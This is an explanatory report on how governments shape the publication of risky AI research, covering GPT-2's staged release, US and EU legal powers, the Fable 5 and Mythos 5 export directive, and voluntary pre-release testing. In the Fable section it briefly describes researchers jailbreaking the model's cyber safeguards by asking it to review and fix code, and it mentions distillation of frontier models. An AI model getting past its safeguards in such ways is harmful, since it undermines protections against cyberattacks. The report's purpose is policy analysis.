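# The role of government in deciding whether AI research is published

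## What counts as publishing AI research, and which officials are involved

AI research means building machine-learning systems, studying them and, increasingly, using them to make other discoveries. Most of its results reach the public as papers, software or models that anyone can try. A small share could do harm if everyone had them, such as a model that is good at breaking into computers or a new attack on an encryption scheme. Governments now help decide what happens to some of these results, most visibly in the United States during 2026.

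Suppose a laboratory's model has found a way to attack a system that many organisations rely on. The laboratory can publish the attack at once, delay until someone has a defence ready, share the details with a few people (such as the system's makers or a government agency), or withhold the result and accept that somebody else may find it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that researchers can always release a result later but cannot take it back once it is published. She adds that anyone who applied this reasoning strictly would hardly publish anything, and that society would lose useful technology as a result.

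### What can leave the laboratory, and what can come back

Here, "release" means any step that gives people outside the developer access to a model or a finding. "Publication" is a release that makes a result, method, code or set of model weights available to anyone who wants it. How far a developer can reverse a release depends mostly on what it has handed over.

A paper cannot be recalled once readers have copies. A journal can retract it, but retraction only marks the paper as unreliable and leaves those copies in place. A method is even harder to contain, because a competent team may need only a paragraph of description to reproduce it, and learning that something is possible can prompt other people to look for a way to do it. Code saves recipients the work of rebuilding the method, and it spreads as easily as a paper.

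Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards through further training. Existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes its download page.

With paid access, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, but the weights stay where they are. The developer can therefore cut off one customer or all of them. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the US government has already required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order would have come too late if Anthropic had published the weights. Customers who lose access still keep the answers they have received, and they can use them to train a rival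 model, a practice known as distillation. A September entry in the US National Security Agency's *News & Highlights* (2026) warns that China-based AI companies are distilling US frontier models on an industrial scale.

A finding made by a model, such as a software flaw or a mathematical proof, is more like a paper than like the model, because it remains after the model is shut down. It can still become less dangerous, as when a software maker repairs the flaw. Anthropic's theoretical attack on one family of encryption methods, which NPR described in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), is a mild case because a fairly simple change would protect closely related methods.

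### Dual-use research and the options short of full publication

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control officials often use "dual-use" more narrowly, for technology with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service uses the narrower sense when it compares advanced AI models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. A researcher might call a program that writes convincing spam dual-use, while an export-control official might not, because it barely fits the narrower definition.

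Much AI research is dual-use in the wide sense, so calling a paper dual-use does not settle whether to publish it. People in the field were already looking for a better test in 2018, when Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported two positions. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, held that researchers should publish potentially harmful work but discuss the technologies or policies that might limit the damage. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security held that in rare cases researchers should not publish. Scharre argued that suppression makes sense when a harmful finding is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. This test is useful because it takes into account how much work publication would save someone with bad intentions, but it is difficult to apply from inside one laboratory, where researchers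 may not know how close their rivals are to the same finding.

Between full publication and silence lie many intermediate options. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort them by content (what the developer releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A developer might publish a paper without its code, for example, or give the code only to academics who ask for it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, gives names to the main choices about timing:

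- delayed release, in which the researcher waits until protective measures are in place;
- staged release, in which weaker versions go out first and the researcher watches what people do with them;
- timed release, on a date announced in advance;
- evented release, which waits for an outside trigger, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing.

The Partnership says that such strategies will often not prevent harmful use permanently, but that they make it more laborious, so fewer people can attempt it, and allow time to prepare.

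Time is useful only if somebody uses it to build a defence, and AI researchers may not know whom to warn, a problem that computer security mostly avoids. Someone who finds a flaw in a piece of software tells the company that makes it, waits for the repair and then publishes, a custom known as coordinated disclosure. The Partnership asks who would receive the equivalent warning about a technique for making realistic fake video, since the weakness lies in human eyesight rather than in a company's product. A government agency is an obvious candidate when no single company can fix the problem, though whether it is a good one depends on the agency.

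### GPT-2, the first public test

Staged release became a public controversy in AI in February 2019. The research laboratory OpenAI had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue a short prompt for several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

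OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the learned numbers, whose count roughly measures a model's size), along with code for generating text. It withheld the full version's 1.5 billion parameters, the training code, and key parts of the dataset. According to Crootof, the company was worried that the model would be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate abuse or spam.

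In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and offered the two larger ones to a limited set of partners working on countermeasures. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the intervals between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In November OpenAI published the full model, including its code and weights. Other developers had released larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to examine.

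Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to attract publicity. Other critics told OpenAI to rename itself "ClosedAI". The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether the company was right to withhold the model, but complained that it had hinted at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

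Later events support part of Lipton's complaint. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, reproduced GPT-2 in August, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model. Withholding the model therefore kept it from others for about six months. OpenAI also found no malicious use of the versions already available, but this is weak evidence for either side, since we would expect the same result whether caution had worked or there had been little danger to begin with.

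The example had more effect on other developers. Crootof reports that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute decided not to release a large version of GROVER, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model on his own and planned to publish it, changed his mind to help establish a norm.

OpenAI made the decision itself throughout and did not ask governments for permission. According to Packt Hub's summary of the announcement, it wanted governments to monitor the effects of AI on society and track what the systems could do.

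Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, shows how much practice had changed by 2026. The company gave a restricted group access in April and, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, expanded access in June from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Anthropic widened the release by adding users, whereas OpenAI had released larger models at each stage. The US government soon became involved in the decision too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

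### The official bodies

Nine bodies recur in disputes over risky AI results. Most of them do other work for most of the time.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Defense Department | Breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US Commerce Department | Develops technical standards, including standards for encryption |
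| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; CAISSI since autumn 2026) | Inside NIST | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | US Commerce Department | Administers export controls on goods, software and technical knowledge |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure |
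| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests frontier models; has no regulatory powers of its own |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | Advises government, business and the public on cyber security |
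| European Commission | Executive of the European Union | Supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and can fine them |

The NSA's role in model releases is new. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

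CAISI is the body AI developers know best. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the models can do.

The centre's standing is weaker than this access suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that it has no permanent basis in law. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, while Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director.

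The table shows formal duties, but actual influence has not matched them closely. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All three accounts rest on unnamed sources, but all describe White House involvement in the centre's work. A developer that shares a result with the centre should probably assume that the White House will hear of it.

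### Order, review and pressure

Officials take part in release decisions in three ways. They can issue a legally binding order with a penalty for refusal, as they did with the export controls on Mythos and Fable. They can conduct a voluntary review, as under the CAISI agreements, where the developer chooses to share a model or draft and is free to ignore the advice. Or they can pressure a developer to do something no law requires, which lawyers call jawboning. An example would be the request the NSA reportedly made in late 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes the story to people familiar with the matter and notes that neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed it.

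Some episodes do not fit one category. Transformer describes the administration as delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6, yet Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

A developer must obey an order even if the official behind it has judged badly. With a review or a request, the developer has to decide how seriously to take the official's opinion, which depends on what the official knows and what the official's position rewards. The officials who know the most may not be the ones with authority. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and had tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on a decision fought over by the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, business leaders and others the president listens to.

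Researchers' expertise and motives can also be questioned. The Partnership on AI observes that few of them have training in risk assessment, and that they have incentives both to publish (careers and market position) and to keep results secret (commercial advantage and caution). Crootof adds that a company may exaggerate a danger to justify withholding a result it wanted to keep secret anyway.

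## What governments can legally forbid

Congress has given no US agency a general power to stop the publication of AI research. Officials who want to stop it have to use a law written for something else, such as patents, nuclear weapons or exports, and each of these laws has gaps. They may also have to defend the order before judges who distrust any attempt to block speech in advance. A developer that defies a lawful order risks fines and sometimes prison.

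### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a government act that forbids speech in advance, such as an injunction against a newspaper or a rule that authors need a licence to publish. When a government instead punishes speech after publication, the public can read the words and judge them, and a prosecutor has to prove the case at trial. A person under an injunction generally has to obey it until a court lifts it, even if it turns out to be unconstitutional, and outsiders cannot read the material to check whether it was dangerous.

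US courts presume that a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published, violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close "malicious" newspapers, but accepted that the government could stop somebody from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart, in the majority, was not convinced that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Lawyers often use his wording as the test. The government would find it hard to show immediate damage from most AI research, because a new method usually does harm only after somebody has spent time building on it.

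The closest precedent for a dangerous technical paper is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb uses radiation from a small fission explosion to compress and ignite its fusion fuel. He said he had relied on unclassified books, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check his draft for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained secret nuclear data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

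Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, because that would also take scientists, materials and a large industrial plant, but he thought the article might save time for a country that had them. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would damage its rights, while a wrong decision against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His argument depends mainly on the size of the possible harm and little on its likelihood, so an official could make the same argument about almost any subject by describing a large enough catastrophe.

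The secret came out during the appeal. A researcher on the magazine's side found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, then set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

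The appeals court heard argument but never ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional, and a trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts. Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions over nuclear data. A government lawyer trying to block a paper on machine learning would have no such statute to cite.

### Secrecy orders and nuclear data

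The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when somebody files a US patent application. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure might harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it faces up to two years in prison and can lose the patent claim, while one who complies can ask for compensation. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

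The Act covers private inventions as well as those the government paid for, as some cryptographers discovered in the 1970s. However, it applies only to inventions disclosed in patent applications, so it doesn't affect a laboratory that never files one. Much AI research is instead published in papers or kept as a trade secret.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information by subject matter. It covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of such material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify the data first. The government interprets the law to mean that a private citizen who works out a weapon design alone has created secret information, which is why lawyers call such data "born secret".

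Because the *Progressive* appeal ended early, it remains unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to apply the "born secret" rule to people who use only public sources. The same question would arise if a model derived details of a nuclear weapon design, but not if a model found software flaws, however dangerous, because Congress has passed no such rule for cyberattacks.

### Contracts, federal money and Directive 189

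Researchers can also sign away some of their freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing to the agency. Frank Snepp had published a book without doing so, and the government took his profits even though it did not claim the book contained classified information.

A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without an official's written approval. It makes exceptions for information already public and for projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. A developer that sells to the military should check which of its teams the clause covers, because its researchers may not know what the sales department has agreed to.

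Such clauses bind only those who accept them, and a court may refuse to enforce one that is too restrictive. Stanford University lost a federal contract for research on an artificial heart because it would not let officials veto the publication of preliminary findings. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington held that the veto violated the First Amendment.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985, limits the restrictions officials should place on federally funded scientists. The administration worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science, and universities worried that agencies would respond with vague restrictions on unclassified work. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary or industrial work. If national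 security requires control over the results of such research, the government must classify them. Officials may restrict unclassified results only if a statute allows it.

This forces an agency either to classify the work, with the procedures and costs that involves, or to leave the researchers free to publish. The executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official cannot simply classify a finding that a private laboratory made with its own money.

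Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and the Pentagon did so in 2010. No president had publicly revoked it by the end of 2025, and the defence contract clause still refers to it. It is executive policy rather than a statute, so a president could replace it without asking Congress. It is also of little direct use to frontier AI developers, since most of their work is privately funded and commercial. University researchers with federal grants have more reason to cite it.

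### Export controls and the exemption for published work

Export controls come closest to a general power over technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations refer to technical knowledge as "technology" and treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports, known as "deemed exports". For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a colleague from abroad is treated as having exported it to that colleague's country.

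The Commerce Department normally makes rules in public, but it can write privately to a company to tell it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. The letters take effect at once, with no chance for others to comment first.

The rules exempt most published information. They don't cover unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without limits on further distribution, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. Submitting a paper to a journal with the intention of publishing it also qualifies. A related exemption covers fundamental research, defined much as in Directive 189, if the researchers are free to publish the results. A laboratory that accepts a government veto over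 publication may therefore lose this exemption while the veto lasts, and should take legal advice before agreeing to one.

The Commerce Department can narrow these exemptions. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do certain files for making guns if they are posted online in a form that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly. The gun-file exception is the closest existing model for a rule on published weights, because it covers files that a machine can run and does not cover ordinary discussion of the subject.

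The US government has already tried to control model weights that developers keep private. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added certain advanced closed-weight models to its controls, in what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold was more than 10^26 computational operations in training (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office.

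They never had to. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the classification for model weights until 19 November 2026. So when Commerce first restricted a particular frontier model in June 2026, the regulations still contained a category for model weights that the department had said it would not enforce.

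### Whether code and weights count as speech

The presumption against prior restraint protects speech, so a developer that relies on it has to show that what it wants to publish is speech. The main cases on whether software counts as speech come from 1990s disputes over encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. A federal trial judge held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one, and found the licensing system an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government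 relaxed its rules in early 2000, and the full court never issued a decision.

CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech, AI Firms Should* (2026) argues that the government may not control AI models because models are code and, under *Bernstein*, code is speech. The argument relies on an appeals ruling that the court withdrew. It also treats weights as though they were a program somebody had written.

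Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more expression than necessary. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function.

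These precedents are harder to apply to model weights than to source code. Source code records a programmer's choices in a form that other programmers can follow, whereas weights come out of an automated training process, and even specialists can read very little from them directly. That makes weights look more like a machine than an essay. The argument for treating them as speech is that researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them, and that developers make many choices in training that affect what a model will say. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but whether weights are speech is a separate question.

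Even if courts protect model weights as speech, *Junger* and *Corley* suggest that the government could restrict them for what they enable people to do. A developer would have a stronger case if officials objected instead to the ideas in the accompanying paper.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

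Amazon researchers then found jailbreaks, prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials learned of the jailbreaks through Amazon's chief executive, which set off a frenzied process within the administration.

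Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says this is the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds, and that a US official confirmed the directive.

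Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers, who were not the target. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the jailbreak, but said it had received only verbal evidence of it. By the company's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and the flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new frontier model releases. It said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that the government had not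 followed such a process here.

The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

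The two accounts disagree about whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new, which could be tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the work. Sacks described the danger but offered no comparable test, so the public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic.

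There were other reasons to doubt the government's motives. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This made it hard for officials to rebut the claim that the directive was a punishment, though it does not show that it was one, since officials under pressure may act only on the case in front of them.

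Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to the Department of Commerce on 18 June. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence and legal authority the department had relied on, whether it had assessed other models by the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. They also asked who could decide to restore access.

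On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for the two models covered by the order and for future models. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised to give government testers more access before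 major releases and to provide computing power for joint research.

### Was access to a model an export?

After Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, lawyers could examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that provision's consultation process.

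The larger difficulty is that answering a question may not count as exporting anything. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user receives replies but not the weights or code. BIS has said in the past that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could answer that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

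Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control. Weights are the best fit, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. A control on weights alone would mainly have shut out the company's own foreign staff, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem. Particular outputs might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to defend, because the government would have to show that the model's filters were too weak to stop such outputs.

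Anthropic might also have invoked the exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible because so many people used Fable. The exemption seems a poor fit for the weights, since Fable's users could not download them or pass them on.

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, which makes litigation software, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed Legion's most urgent complaint and much of the pressure for a quick ruling.

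Commerce has since claimed more authority over the remote use of hardware. Its November 2026 rule restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to change this, which Congress has not passed. The new rule does not settle whether a customer who asks a finished model a question receives an export.

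### What the European Commission can order

The European Union has the kind of statute that the United States lacks, the AI Act. The Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US rule. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

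The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

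Providers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission no general power to stop a paper. Providers have more definite protections than Anthropic had in June, because the legislation sets out the grounds for action and the route of appeal. These protections do not guarantee good judgment, and a company might still have to withdraw a product while it disputed the evidence.

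### One finding in three forms

Suppose a private US laboratory trains a general-purpose model and discovers a method that makes the model very good at finding flaws in the control software of power stations. The laboratory has no federal funding and has not applied for a patent. It could publish a paper on the method, post the weights for anyone to download, or sell access to the model.

| Power | Paper | Open weights | Paid service |
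|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Exempt if published or submitted for open publication | Probably exempt once public, unless Commerce writes an exception; more exposed before then | Commerce claimed this power in June 2026, on disputed grounds |
| US court injunction | Heavy presumption against it | Unsettled, because courts have not decided how far weights are speech | Unsettled, but the government can argue that it is regulating a product |
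| EU AI Act | No general power to stop it | Commission can order withdrawal from the EU market | Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

If the laboratory applied for a patent, the government could then issue a secrecy order forbidding it to disclose the method. A publication clause in a defence contract might also forbid disclosure. The "born secret" rule would apply only if the paper or the model revealed restricted nuclear data.

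The law gives the most protection to the paper, which nobody can recall, and the least to the paid service, which the laboratory can switch off in minutes. This makes sense for protecting speech but is awkward for managing danger. An official who fears the method has little power to stop the paper and may put pressure on the service instead, because an order will work there. Timing matters most for open weights. A Commerce letter that arrives before the upload could at least delay it while lawyers argue over the exemption, but one that arrives a day later would be too late.

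## Voluntary review before release and how it works

Since US law gives officials few ways to stop a release, they have mostly asked developers to show them models beforehand. This is a partnership if the developer shares a model or finding early, officials test it and comment, and the developer decides what to do next. The developer can fix a fault, delay the release, or go ahead on the planned date even if officials object.

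Under licensing, a developer may not release anything until an official approves it. The United States regulates new medicines this way, so a drug stays off the market if the Food and Drug Administration refuses it or never answers. In a voluntary partnership, the developer can release its work even if officials never answer.

Some systems fall between voluntary review and mandatory approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify the US competition authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days, but they can complete the deal if the authorities take no action in that time.

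A developer can join a review freely and then promise not to release until testing ends. Until then, it has given up the decision about whether to release, even though the scheme is called voluntary. Before joining, a developer should find out what happens if officials miss their deadline and whether it may release over their objection.

### The American and British testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies gave it access to major new models before and after release, and the institute offered feedback on how to make them safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps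 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary agreements. Britain has no major AI developer, so without these agreements its officials would first see the models on release. Developers get a second team of specialist testers. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their findings on the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, AP reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

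Voluntary agreements give testers no right to access a model, as the British institute found in 2026. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute published a letter that month saying no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

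On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of US policy, although British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

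### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, as published on the White House website, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test for identifying the models of most concern and a voluntary procedure for reviewing them.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order contains no figure or example to show developers where the threshold lies. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model qualifies without learning why.

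The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes this decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), Cooley, another law firm, contrasts the secret benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. A developer can compare its training run with the European threshold before contacting any official.

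The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify under it. The review applies only to models and does not cover papers, such as one describing a cheaper training method or a new attack on an encryption scheme.

The voluntary procedure allows a developer to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
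- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners. Press reports, including *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), often describe them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long partners may have exclusive access to the model. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March could give it to partners on 31 March and still be months from a public launch. The order does not extend the 30 days if the testers need longer.

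In return for access, the government must accept requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and limits on how it uses and discloses what it receives. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also warns that a government store of these details could become a target for hackers.

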